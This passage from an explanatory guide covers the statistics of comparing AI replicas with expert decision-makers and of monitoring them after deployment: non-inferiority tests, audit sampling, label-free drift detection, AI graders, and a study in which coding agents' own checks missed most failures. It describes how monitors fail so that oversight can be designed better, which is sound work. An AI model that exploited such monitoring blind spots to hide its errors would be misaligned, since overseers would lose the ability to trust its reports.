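In a parallel run, the replica receives each live case at the same time as the expert and records a decision that nobody acts on. The clinic learns how the replica performs on this month's calls, including those on bad telephone lines. But the nurse still conducts the conversation, so the clinic doesn't learn whether the replica would have asked worse questions or whether callers would have told it less. And if the nurse sees a caller that day whom the replica would have put in the routine queue, the clinic can't observe what would have happened had the caller waited.

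Blinded re-judging gives a stronger comparison when outcomes are late or missing. Senior doctors listen to a recording of the call and see the nurse's and the software's decisions in random order, without knowing which is which. This stops them from favouring a colleague, but they may share the nurse's mistakes. They should also have the same information as the nurse. If they read only a transcript, they can't credit the nurse for noticing that the caller was struggling for breath, and the comparison will favour the software.

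The strongest design is random assignment. The clinic's telephone system sends each live caller to a nurse or to the software by chance, and the clinic follows up everyone in the same way. The two groups should then differ only in who handled the call, so a difference in outcomes reflects the full effect of using the software instead of a nurse, including the effects of poor questions and misunderstood advice. This design exposes real people to a replica that may be worse, so an operator should use it only after the weaker designs have given good results.

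When the law or the risk requires a person to decide, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) suggests randomising the AI's advice instead. A person decides every case but sees the AI's recommendation in only some of them. This directly measures whether the advice helps, but it gives only a range of possible results for the AI deciding alone. People also stayed in charge in MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening in which researchers randomly assigned women either to radiologists supported by AI or to the standard reading by two radiologists.

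### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

Suppose the clinic randomly assigns 400 calls, half to the nurses and half to the software. The nurses make 10 errors (5%) and the software makes 18 (9%). The difference is not statistically significant by a standard test, but the trial was too small to show that the software is as good as the nurses. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +9 percentage points, so the software's error rate could be slightly lower than the nurses' or nearly three times as high.

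A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the replica is unacceptably worse, and the data have to rule this out. Before the comparison begins, the operator chooses a *non-inferiority margin*, δ, which is the largest shortfall against the experts that it will accept. The two hypotheses are:

- null hypothesis: replica's error rate − experts' error rate ≥ δ
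- alternative hypothesis: replica's error rate − experts' error rate < δ

Under the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), a guide for drug companies, a product passes if the whole 95% confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. This is the same as a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. If the margin is one point, the clinic's software fails because the interval extends to nine points.

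Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, describe five possible results. With a margin of one point, they could look like this:

| 95% interval for the replica's error rate minus the experts' | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −1.2 to −0.2 points | Better than the experts |
| −0.6 to 0.6 points | Non-inferior |
| −0.5 to 1.7 points | Inconclusive |
| 0.2 to 0.8 points | Non-inferior, but worse than the experts |
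| 1.3 to 2.5 points | Worse by more than the margin |

An interval from 0.2 to 0.8 is especially easy to misreport, because the replica has passed the test even though the data show that it is worse than the experts. Operators should therefore publish the interval as well as the pass or fail result.

The result depends heavily on the margin, which *Superiority and non-inferiority* treats as the smallest difference that matters and which researchers can find by consulting clinicians and patients. Europe's medicines regulator, the EMA, requires both a clinical and a statistical justification for the margin and offers no universal rule. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 8 percentage points among the 58 trials that used a difference between two proportions. If nurses are wrong 5% of the time, that margin would let the software be wrong almost 13%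 of the time. Even a one-point margin would allow nearly 120 extra errors a year in a clinic that takes 1,000 calls a month. A clinic might accept that many needless appointments but want a much smaller margin for missed heart attacks.

Schumi and Wittes warn that carelessness tends to make a non-inferiority trial easier to pass. If a fault in the telephone system sends half the callers in each group to the wrong side, nurses and software will each handle half of both groups, and the groups' error rates will look alike. Poor follow-up has a similar effect. Suppose the true error rates are 5% and 7%, but the clinic discovers only half the errors on each side. The observed rates are then 2.5% and 3.5%, and a two-point gap looks like one point. Very easy cases can also make a poor replica look as good as an expert, so the test needs cases that a bad decision-maker would get wrong.

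Small declines can also add up. Schumi and Wittes describe "biocreep", in which each new drug is slightly worse than the last but stays within the margin. If a clinic compares each version of its software only with the previous one and allows a one-point decline each time, the fifth version could be nearly five points worse than the nurses.

### How many cases a comparison needs

*Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives a standard formula for two groups of equal size. When the replica and the experts are equally good, it becomes:

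n per arm ≈ (z_α + z_β)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected error rates of the experts and the replica. For a one-sided test at 2.5%, z_α is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that an equally good replica passes, z_β is 0.84. If both have a 5% error rate and the margin is one percentage point, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.095 / 0.0001, or about 7,500 cases per arm. The formula is approximate and becomes unreliable when error rates are very close to zero.

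| Margin | Cases per arm | Time needed at 500 calls per arm each month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | About 30,000 | 5 years |
| 1 point | About 7,500 | 15 months |
| 2 points | About 1,900 | Almost 4 months |
| 5 points | About 300 | Under 3 weeks |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases the trial needs. A small clinic therefore can't prove on its own that its software's error rate is within half a point of its nurses', and would have to pool its results with those of other clinics. A replica that is better than the experts needs a smaller trial. If its true error rate is 4% and the experts' is 5%, it should pass with a one-point margin after about 1,700 cases per arm, because its error rate is two points below the 6% limit.

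The clinic also needs fewer calls if both sides judge the same ones, as in a parallel run. Suppose each side is wrong on 5% of calls, including 3% on which both are wrong. The nurses alone are then wrong on 2%, and the software alone on another 2%. The term in square brackets falls from 0.095 to 0.04, and the clinic needs about 3,100 calls in total instead of 15,000. If the only choices are urgent and routine, the doctors have to re-judge only the 125 or so disagreements, because when the two sides agree, they are either both right or both wrong. The doctors will then know which side was wrong more often, though not how often both were wrong.

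Another approach is to test the replica against a fixed limit on its error rate. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026), experts judge an AI system's answers to pilot tasks before launch. The system then releases answers without review only under rules that pass a statistical test, and experts handle the remaining tasks. For a single rule chosen in advance, 59 correct answers in a row are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. On questions about financial reports, the share of tasks the AI handled alone rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as experts judged more answers, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. This method needs far fewer cases than a comparison with experts. But if the experts are wrong only 1% of the time, a replica could pass a 5% limit and still make several times as many errors as they do.

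### Keeping some cases with the experts

A good result at launch applies to the callers, medical knowledge and software at the time. The clinic can keep the comparison up to date by continuing to send a small random share of calls to nurses. This would show how well current nurses handle current callers, which the clinic can't learn from monitoring the software alone. It would also provide new decisions for retraining the software and keep some nurses in practice.

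The calls that go to nurses have to be chosen at random, because nurses who get only the difficult calls will look worse than they are. There also have to be enough of them to detect a difference in error rates. If 5% of the clinic's 1,000 monthly calls go to nurses, it has 600 nurse calls after a year, and its estimate of the difference has a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The clinic would probably notice if the software's error rate doubled from 5% to 10%, but not if it rose to 6%. A company with 100,000 cases a month that sent the same share to experts could measure the difference to within about 0.6 points in one month.

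### When experts disagree

Experts often disagree, which makes fidelity hard to interpret. The economist Emily Leslie and colleagues describe a 1932 study of New Jersey judges who received convicted defendants at random. The most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of defendants and the most lenient 33.6%. Perfect replicas of these two judges would disagree on at least 24% of the same defendants, and their fidelity would not show which judge was right.

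Disagreement among experts also limits how high a replica's fidelity can go. Suppose each nurse gives the usual answer on 90% of calls and departs from it at random on the rest. Two nurses will agree on 82% of calls, because both give the usual answer on 81% and both depart from it on 1%. Software that always gives the usual answer will agree with any one nurse on 90% of calls. A manager who expected 100% might reject it, although it agrees with the nurses more often than they agree with one another. An operator should therefore measure how often the experts agree with one another before judging a replica's fidelity.

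### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a formal procedure. They designed it for researchers who want a language model to label data in place of people, but a clinic could use it for triage. It works as follows:

1. At least three nurses and the software judge the same 50 to 100 calls.
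2. Set one nurse aside. On each call, check whether the software or that nurse agrees better with the remaining nurses.
3. Calculate the share of calls on which the software does at least as well as the nurse, and the share on which the nurse does at least as well as the software. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the software's share is significantly greater than the nurse's share minus an allowance, ε.
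5. Repeat this for every nurse, with a correction for making several tests. The software passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance, ε, reflects the higher cost of using people. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. An allowance of 0.2 is generous. Suppose that on 100 calls the nurse agrees better with the others on 18, the software agrees better on 10, and they tie on 72. Ties count for both, so the nurse scores 90% and the software 82%. The gap is well within the 20-point allowance, so the software wins against this nurse, even though the nurse did better almost twice as often. That may suit a researcher on a small budget, but an organisation worried about a hidden fall in quality should choose a much smaller allowance and test more cases.

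Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompting. Success also varied within tasks. When judging photographs of skin lesions, every model passed on colour features, but the models struggled with shape.

The test measures how closely a model matches a panel of experts, not how accurate it is. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the task is to choose between categories, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the highest possible score, even when the majority is wrong.

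A newer version does not require the same people to judge every case, which suits a clinic where nurses work different shifts. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) repeatedly draw three human judgments of each case, replace one with the model's, and measure how much the panel's disagreement changes. The model passes if the increase in disagreement is clearly below 10%. Eighteen models made 201 attempts on 20 datasets. They passed 35% of the time with one standard prompting method and 47% when each used its best method. The strongest, Gemini-3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets.

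One set of images had reliable right answers, so Omar and colleagues could use it to check the test. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but people were right about 94% of the time on those images. On harder tasks the majority will be wrong more often, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared by people and models limit every test based on human judgments.

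The result also means little when people barely agree. A model that answered at random began to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Comparing the replica and the experts against real outcomes avoids the problem of shared mistakes, but selective labels can leave some outcomes unseen. D'Amour ran into this problem while advising a company that was exploring how machine learning could improve and scale up its loan officers' decisions on small loans. If the AI rejected an applicant whom an officer had approved, the company could check whether that person repaid. But if the AI approved someone whom an officer had refused, there was no repayment record because no loan had been made.

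Suppose officers approved 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 45 of those borrowers defaulted. A replica would also approve 600, including 500 of the same people, 25 of whom defaulted. The officers rejected the other 100, so nobody knows how many of them would have defaulted. The replica's total could be anywhere from 25 defaults, far fewer than the officers' 45, to 125, far more. Reporting only the 5% default rate among the 500 shared approvals would make the replica look good by leaving out the 100 applicants that only the replica would approve.

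Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, offer a remedy called contraction, which uses differences between decision-makers. Suppose a lenient officer approves 800 of 1,000 applicants and a strict officer approves 600 of another 1,000, of whom 45 default. The steps are:

1. Take the lenient officer's 800 loans, all of which have known outcomes.
2. Use the replica to rank them by risk, and remove the riskiest 200.
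3. Count the defaults among the remaining 600.
4. Compare this with the strict officer's 45 defaults.

If only 36 of the 600 borrowers defaulted, the replica chose the extra refusals better than the strict officer did. Both approve the same share of applicants, so the replica can't look better just by lending less.

The method works only if applicants are assigned to officers randomly or almost randomly. Otherwise the lenient officer may have had safer applicants. The officers must also differ in leniency, and an officer must affect repayment only by approving or refusing the loan. If the lenient officer also helps borrowers plan their repayments, for example, the comparison fails. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) formalizes these conditions by treating the assignment of decision-makers as an instrumental variable, a source of random variation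 that lets researchers separate the effect of a decision from the reasons for it.

Even when the conditions hold, contraction tests the replica only on applicants the lenient officer approved, after that officer has removed the worst ones. If the officer rejected people who had submitted forged documents, and the replica can't recognise forgeries, the test won't detect this. Adding more officers doesn't help if they all refuse the same kind of applicant. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using the experts' agreement in place of the missing outcome where there is good reason to think the agreement comes from expertise. If it comes from a shared prejudice, the replica will learn that prejudice.

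*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines how New York City judges decided whether to jail or release defendants before trial. Researchers can observe whether a defendant commits a crime or misses a court date only if the judge releases that person. In one simulation, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The study used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, as in contraction. Its estimate of the effect of replacing all the judges' decisions also relies on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. If judges jailed people because of something they noticed in court, the estimate is too favourable to the algorithm. Judges may also have aims that were not built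 into the algorithm, such as preventing violent crime in particular.

Randomly assigning live cases removes the need for some of these assumptions. Suppose a lender randomly sends 1,000 applicants to its officers and 1,000 to the replica, and each side approves 600. Of those approved, 60 of the officers' borrowers default and 45 of the replica's do. The lender doesn't know how many of the refused applicants would have defaulted, but random assignment should have given each side about the same number of bad risks. The replica must therefore have refused about 15 more applicants who would have defaulted than the officers did. Since both sides refused 400 people, it must also have refused about 15 fewer who would have repaid. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the same reasoning to compare people who receive AI advice with people who don't. According to D'Amour, their method also gives a narrower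 range for the AI alone than the approach of Lakkaraju and colleagues.

### Which experts to compare against

A replica can be better than some experts and worse than others. Suppose four nurses take the same number of calls and have error rates of 2%, 4%, 5% and 9%, which average 5%. Software with an error rate of 4.5% is better than the average but worse than two of the four nurses. If callers used to reach a nurse at random, replacing all four would slightly reduce the total number of errors. But if the clinic used to send the most worrying calls to its best nurse, the switch could make care worse for the people at greatest risk.

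The average is therefore the right comparison for an organisation replacing every expert, provided it weights each expert by their share of the real work. The best expert is a better comparison when the organisation could keep that person or train others to the same standard. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct (Courthouse News, *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*). An algorithm might beat the average judge mainly by correcting that group's mistakes, in which case helping those judges might be better than replacing every judge.

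The comparison should also reflect the experts' real working conditions. Schumi and Wittes call for a "fair fight" and warn against comparing a new drug with too low a dose of the old one. A clinic would make the same mistake if it compared its software with nurses who had only a transcript. Giving nurses half an hour for a call that normally takes five minutes could unfairly favor them.

The experts actually available may be different again. At night, when no nurse is on duty, the alternative to the software might be a recorded message, while during the day it might be a nurse who uses the same software for advice. A trial that compares the software only with unaided nurses could find that the software is better, and so lead the clinic to use it alone during the day even if nurses using it would do better still.

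## How can quality be watched once the experts have stopped deciding?

After the clinic's nurses leave, the software decides each new call, but there is no right answer to score its decision against. The clinic can look for warning signs that don't depend on right answers, or it can pay people to review some of the decisions. Warning signs cost very little to collect, but they miss some of the most dangerous errors.

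### Monitoring without right answers

*Label-free monitoring* means estimating whether a model has got worse without knowing the right answers. The simplest way is to compare current cases with those from launch. The clinic could record callers' ages, symptoms and medicines in the first month and raise an alarm if a later month looks very different. Guan and colleagues describe similar checks on a model's outputs, such as how often it gives each answer and how confident it is.

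If the replica is a language model, the baseline should come from launch, not from training. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that these models learn from huge, often unknown collections of text and aren't trained for one task in one group of patients. A new mix of patients therefore won't necessarily make them worse, whereas it would worsen a model trained on one hospital's records.

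A small change in a model's inputs can seriously harm quality even when much larger changes do not. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, altered pictures of handwritten digits in several ways and gave them to a network trained on clean ones. Shifting the digits' position looked least harmful to the human eye, but it was the only change that consistently raised the network's error rate above the limit they had set.

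Quality can also fall when the inputs don't change. After the drug warning described earlier, the same people ring with the same symptoms, but for some of them the right answer is now "urgent" instead of "routine". Guan and colleagues call this concept shift and give the example of a new clinical guideline. Comparing inputs or outputs can't detect it, because the calls are the same and the software keeps giving them the same answers.

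A more refined method uses the model's confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, call theirs Average Thresholded Confidence. It works as follows:

1. Take old cases with known answers and calculate the model's error rate on them.
2. Find the confidence level that the same share of those cases falls below.
3. Count the share of new cases that fall below that level. This is the estimated error rate now.

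Suppose the clinic's software made 1,000 calls in the past. It was wrong on 100 of the 1,000, and its confidence was below 70% on 100, though not necessarily the same ones. If its confidence is below 70% on 150 of this month's 1,000 calls, the estimated error rate is 15%. In tests on images and text, Garg and colleagues' estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

However, the estimate rises only if the model becomes less confident. If the software is still 95% confident about callers who take the new drug after the warning, its new errors don't affect the estimate. The same is true when an overconfident student model is given a case of an unfamiliar illness.

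Garg and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can work for every type of change. For example, suppose 180 of every 1,000 callers have a fever, and the software marks exactly those callers as urgent. Half of them need a doctor that day, and so do 10 of the 820 without a fever, so the software makes 100 errors. The next month, 340 callers have a fever. If callers with and without a fever need a doctor at the same rates as before, the software now makes about 178 errors. But if a serious infection has raised the number of callers who need a doctor to 300, of whom 270 have a fever, it still makes 100. The software receives the same inputs and gives the same answers in both cases, so the clinic can't calculate from them whether the error rate is 18% or 10% without knowing why more callers had a fever.

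An operator can also give each case to a second model and count disagreements, but this misses mistakes that both models make. Suppose two models sort calls into urgent and routine. Each is wrong on 6% of calls, and both are wrong on 5%, so they disagree on 2%. If the new drug then causes both to misjudge the same additional 4% of calls, each is wrong on 10%, but they still disagree on 2%. Models that learned from the same nurses' records, or from much the same text, are especially likely to share mistakes.

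*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a formal test that raises an alarm when a model's errors seem to have increased, while limiting false alarms. But Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that such tests depend on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check, and that they usually need many cases. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adds that these tests can't measure the size of a decline. An alarm from label-free monitoring is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is weak evidence that quality hasn't fallen.

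### Checking repeatedly without false alarms

An operator will want to check the model against right answers as they arrive. Ordinary statistical tests are unsuitable for this because repeating them makes a false alarm more likely. If the clinic tests each month's errors separately and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. After a few false alarms, staff may start to ignore the alarm.

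A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often anyone checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed one with these steps:

1. Before release, measure the model's error rate on cases with known answers and calculate an upper bound, U, on the true rate.
2. Choose a tolerance, ε, such as two percentage points.
3. After each new case with a known answer, calculate a lower bound, L, on the average error rate since release.
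4. Raise an alarm if L > U + ε.

L is set lower than an ordinary lower bound because it has to hold at every moment, not just once. If U and L each have a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Unlike a comparison of inputs, the test ignores harmless changes.

The test can be slow to detect a fall in quality, though. If a replica is wrong on 2% of cases for a year and 4% for the next, the average since release is still only 3%. Operators can start new tests along the way to catch the fall sooner, but they then have to accept an occasional false alarm. Like other comparisons with a replica's own past, the test also can't show that a replica was worse than the experts from the start.

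Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use a method based on betting. For each new case with a known answer, they calculate how far the model's prediction was from the truth, then work out what share of earlier predictions were at least as far off. If nothing has changed, this share, p, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that p will be low. Each bet multiplies the gambler's money by

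1 − (p − 0.5)

A surprisingly bad prediction with p = 0.1 multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4, and a good one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $100 is at most 1%. An operator can therefore check the total after every case and raise an alarm if it reaches $100. The full method also lets the gambler bet on high values of p or not bet at all.

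The standard betting test can raise an alarm over a harmless change, or even an improvement. WATCH adjusts for mild changes in the inputs and runs a second test on the inputs alone. If both tests raise an alarm, the new cases are probably too different from the old ones for the model to handle. If only the main test raises one, the right answers have probably changed, as they did after the drug warning.

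In experiments on medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors, WATCH detected a harmful change after an average of 116 to 190 cases, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. Both had a 1% limit on false alarms. Prinster and colleagues later found that their theory also had to assume that the order of past cases doesn't affect the next one, but they report that this doesn't change the experiments. The more serious limitation for a clinic is that WATCH received the right answer for every case. A clinic that learns only ten right answers a week would need about 12 weeks to collect 116.

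### How many decisions to audit

An *audit sample* is a random selection of the replica's decisions that qualified people judge again. The clinic could ask a former nurse to listen to ten recorded calls a week and decide whether the software sorted each one correctly. This avoids the long wait for outcomes, but ten calls a week provide little information.

Suppose the software used to be wrong on 2% of calls and is now wrong on 4%. A standard formula gives the number of audited calls the clinic needs:

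n ≈ [z_α·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β·√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ is the new one. z_α is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false alarm, and z_β is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The result is about 390 calls, which take 39 weeks to audit. The clinic would expect about eight errors among them if nothing had changed and about 16 if the rate had doubled. It would raise an alarm at around 13.

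| Rise in the error rate | Audited cases needed | Time at ten audits a week |
|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 3% | About 1,400 | 2 years 8 months |
| From 2% to 4% | About 390 | 39 weeks |
| From 2% to 6% | About 115 | 12 weeks |

These figures assume that the clinic knows the old error rate exactly, that auditors make no mistakes, and that the clinic tests the results only once, at the end. A sequential test that allows weekly checks would usually need more cases for the same chance of detecting the rise, though it can detect a very large rise sooner.

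The number of audits needed hardly depends on how many decisions the replica makes. For a company with 100,000 cases a month, 390 audits would cost little and could take just a week. The clinic takes 1,000 calls a month, so it would have to audit more than a third of them to get an answer within a month. An organisation that uses one model for several jobs can pool the results. Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses the same model to summarise hospital stays, write up consultations and prepare instructions for patients going home. Each job produces too few omissions to attract attention, but the pooled results show that the model leaves things out when the input is too long.

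An audit that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. By the rule of three, if auditors find no errors in n randomly chosen cases, that limit is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is because, at an error rate of p, the chance of n correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 100 correct decisions, the error rate could still be about 3%. To show a rate below one in 1,000, the clinic would need about 3,000 correct decisions in a row, which would take nearly six years at ten a week.

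### Auditing risky calls more often

The clinic can learn more from the same number of audits by auditing more of the calls where mistakes are likely or dangerous. Suppose 10% of calls are risky, for example because the caller has chest pain or takes blood thinners, and suppose the software is wrong on 11% of these and 1% of the rest, or 2% overall. A simple random sample of 400 calls would contain about 40 risky ones, so the estimated error rate on risky calls would have a margin of error of almost ten percentage points. If the clinic audits 200 risky calls and 200 others, that margin falls to about four points.

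The clinic then has to correct for the way it chose the calls. Its auditors would find about 24 errors in the 400 calls, or 6%, which is three times the true rate. Weighting each group by its share of all calls gives the right answer:

0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

If a call had a one-in-50 chance of selection, an error on it stands for 50 errors among all calls. This can make the overall estimate unstable if the clinic concentrates too heavily on risky calls and samples too few of the others. With 360 risky calls and only 40 others, a single error among the 40 would add more than two percentage points to the estimated overall rate.

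Every call must also have some chance of being selected, because an audit limited to the software's low-confidence calls would never find its confident mistakes. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that AI models screen outputs often and cheaply, and that people review the ones they flag. This is a sensible use of people's time, but it has the same weakness unless people also review a random sample of the outputs that the AI didn't flag.

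### AI graders

An AI grader can grade every call for less than a nurse would charge to grade a few dozen. In their NIST report, Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated monitoring with human checks as an open question.

An AI grader may share the replica's blind spots. If both learned medicine from texts written before the drug warning, the grader will approve the replica's outdated decisions. If both receive only a transcript, neither has any information about a caller's breathing. Kellogg and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations test AI graders separately on each quality they judge and keep checking them once they are in use.

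*Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical technique from 2023, combines many AI grades with a few expert ones. Experts grade a random sample that the AI has also graded, which shows how far the AI's grades are off on average. The operator then corrects the AI's overall figure by that amount. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is:

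estimated error rate = AI's figure for all decisions − (AI's figure for the expert sample − experts' figure for the same sample)

Suppose an AI grader marks 3% of 10,000 decisions as wrong. In a separate random sample of 400, experts find 16 errors, or 4%. The AI marks ten of the 400 as wrong, or 2.5%, including eight of the 16 real errors and two correct decisions. Its rate in the sample is 1.5 points too low, so adding 1.5 points to its original 3% gives an estimated error rate of 4.5%, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The experts' grades alone would give 4% with a margin of 1.9 points. Adding the AI grades narrows the margin about as much as having experts grade another 190 cases would.

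The gain depends on how often the AI grader disagrees with the experts. In this example they disagree on 2.5% of decisions, which is less than the replica's error rate. If the replica were wrong on 2% of decisions and the grader disagreed with the experts on 5%, adding the AI grades would make the estimate less precise. A replica that makes few errors therefore needs a very accurate grader. *PPI++* (2023) acknowledges that the original technique can do worse than expert labels alone and introduces a version that relies less on the AI's grades when they are poor.

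Zhang and colleagues build this correction into Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test. At each step, the operator has a few expert grades and many AI grades. The limit on false alarms holds no matter how bad the AI grader is. In their experiments, which included monitoring a language model with an AI judge, the combined test detected problems sooner and more accurately than existing tests that used only expert labels or none. The method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) also allows repeated checks, and it uses AI judgments to choose which cases people should audit.

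These methods correct the AI grader's average error, but they can still miss a rare kind of call that both the replica and the grader get wrong. If such calls are one in 1,000, a random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none. The grader can also change over time. If the share of decisions it marks as wrong suddenly rises, the cause could be the replica or the grader. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses this problem. The clinic could check by having the grader mark a fixed set of old decisions again. If those marks have changed, the grader is at least part of the cause.

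### Using expert judgments to decide what AI may release

Cho and Sun's study of financial questions also shows how much expert work it takes to decide which answers an AI may release without review. One model answered 8,495 questions, and a stronger model scored each answer from 0 to 1 and suggested improvements. On the questions used for calibration, accuracy rose from 54% on the first attempt to 89% on the tenth, still below the 95% that Cho and Sun required of released answers.

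They tried releasing any answer once the second model had given high scores several times in a row. With thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95, the AI could handle 77% to 87% of the questions, but 5.7% to 8.2% of the released answers were wrong. Their own method used expert judgments to choose the rule. With 5,000 judgments, it nearly always required a perfect score, which let the AI handle a quarter of the questions.

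Showing that a rule is safe can be harder than finding a safe rule. On a set of especially difficult questions, the strictest rule released wrong answers about 1.5% of the time. Yet 800 expert judgments were never enough to approve it under a 5% limit, and were enough under a 10% limit in 22 of 30 repetitions. The number of judgments needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the limit. In simulations, narrowing the gap from five percentage points to one raised the number needed from 600 to 16,300.

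Cho and Sun also prove that an operator can't replace these judgments with more data from the AI. However many records the operator collected, two systems could produce identical answers and perfect scores even though experts would find the error rate below the limit in one and above it in the other.

This study used corrected answers from a public benchmark as its "expert" judgments, so it doesn't show how well the method works when experts disagree or make mistakes. The guarantee also depends on the models and the kinds of question staying the same after launch. A clinic that used this method would still need audits to detect later changes.

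### Checks that AI agents write for themselves

Some replicas are programs written by an AI agent, which can also write automatic checks for them. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested whether such checks detect failures. Agents wrote and improved programs for five tasks: two arcade games, a survival game, managing the number of servers for an online service, and compiling a daily report from several apps. The agents had instructions to write checks on the things each program relied on.

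The researchers then changed how each environment worked, for example by altering what an action did. They counted a program as failing when it lost more than half of its usual performance. They also tested a general monitor on the same runs. It learned the normal range of many recorded quantities from 20 ordinary runs and raised an alarm when a run fell outside that range. The results below are for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

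| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the general monitor | General monitor's alarms when the program still worked after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 5% | 69% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 18% | 58% |
| Managing servers | 25 | 64% | 0% | 52% |
| Daily reports | 28 | 89% | 61% | 40% |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

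The agents' checks mostly covered the wrong things. In a game where the player's submarine has to pick up divers, one program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one each time the submarine reached a diver. After the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached any, so the check never ran and raised no alarm. A clinic could make the same mistake by checking that every call marked urgent gets an appointment. If the software stopped marking calls as urgent, the check would find nothing wrong.

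A simple rule, raising an alarm when the number of successes fell below half the usual level, worked better where the program could observe its own success. In the two arcade games and the server task, it missed 7% to 9% of failures and raised an alarm in at most 11% of the cases where the program still worked. Telling Codex that only its checks would call it back also helped. New programs then missed 6% of failures in Seaquest instead of 69%, and none in the daily reports instead of 95%. Three open models still missed 84% to 100% of failures in the daily reports.

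Codex could usually repair the programs once someone brought it back to work on them. In the three tasks where the researchers measured this, it fixed at least 90% of the failures that had raised no alarm.

The percentages are uncertain because there were few programs and a handful of changes caused most of the failures. Cao and colleagues also studied very large drops in performance. A replica whose error rate rises from 2% to 4% still makes 98% as many correct decisions as before, so a rule triggered only when successes halve would miss the change.

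### Checking the auditors

All these methods except label-free monitoring depend on somebody knowing the right answer, but auditors make mistakes. A common one is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without examining it properly. Kellogg and colleagues list it among the main difficulties of human oversight and recommend that developers experiment with ways to reduce it.

Rare errors make the problem worse. When the software is right on 98% of calls, so is an auditor who approves everything without listening. If auditors catch only half of the software's errors, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% looks like a rise from 1% to 2%, and the clinic needs about 790 audits to detect it instead of 390. If the auditors used to catch every error but have come to trust the software and now catch half, the reported rate stays at 2% while the true rate rises to 4%.

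Auditors are less likely to be swayed if they record their own decision before they see the software's. This takes longer than checking an answer, and it is harder for work such as letters or reports, which can be good in many ways. Some disagreements will also be the auditor's mistake. Suppose the software is wrong on 2% of calls and the auditor on 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 6.8% of calls. If the clinic counts every disagreement as an error by the software, it will conclude that the software is worse than the auditor, when it is better. A second expert should therefore settle disagreements by judging those cases again, blind.

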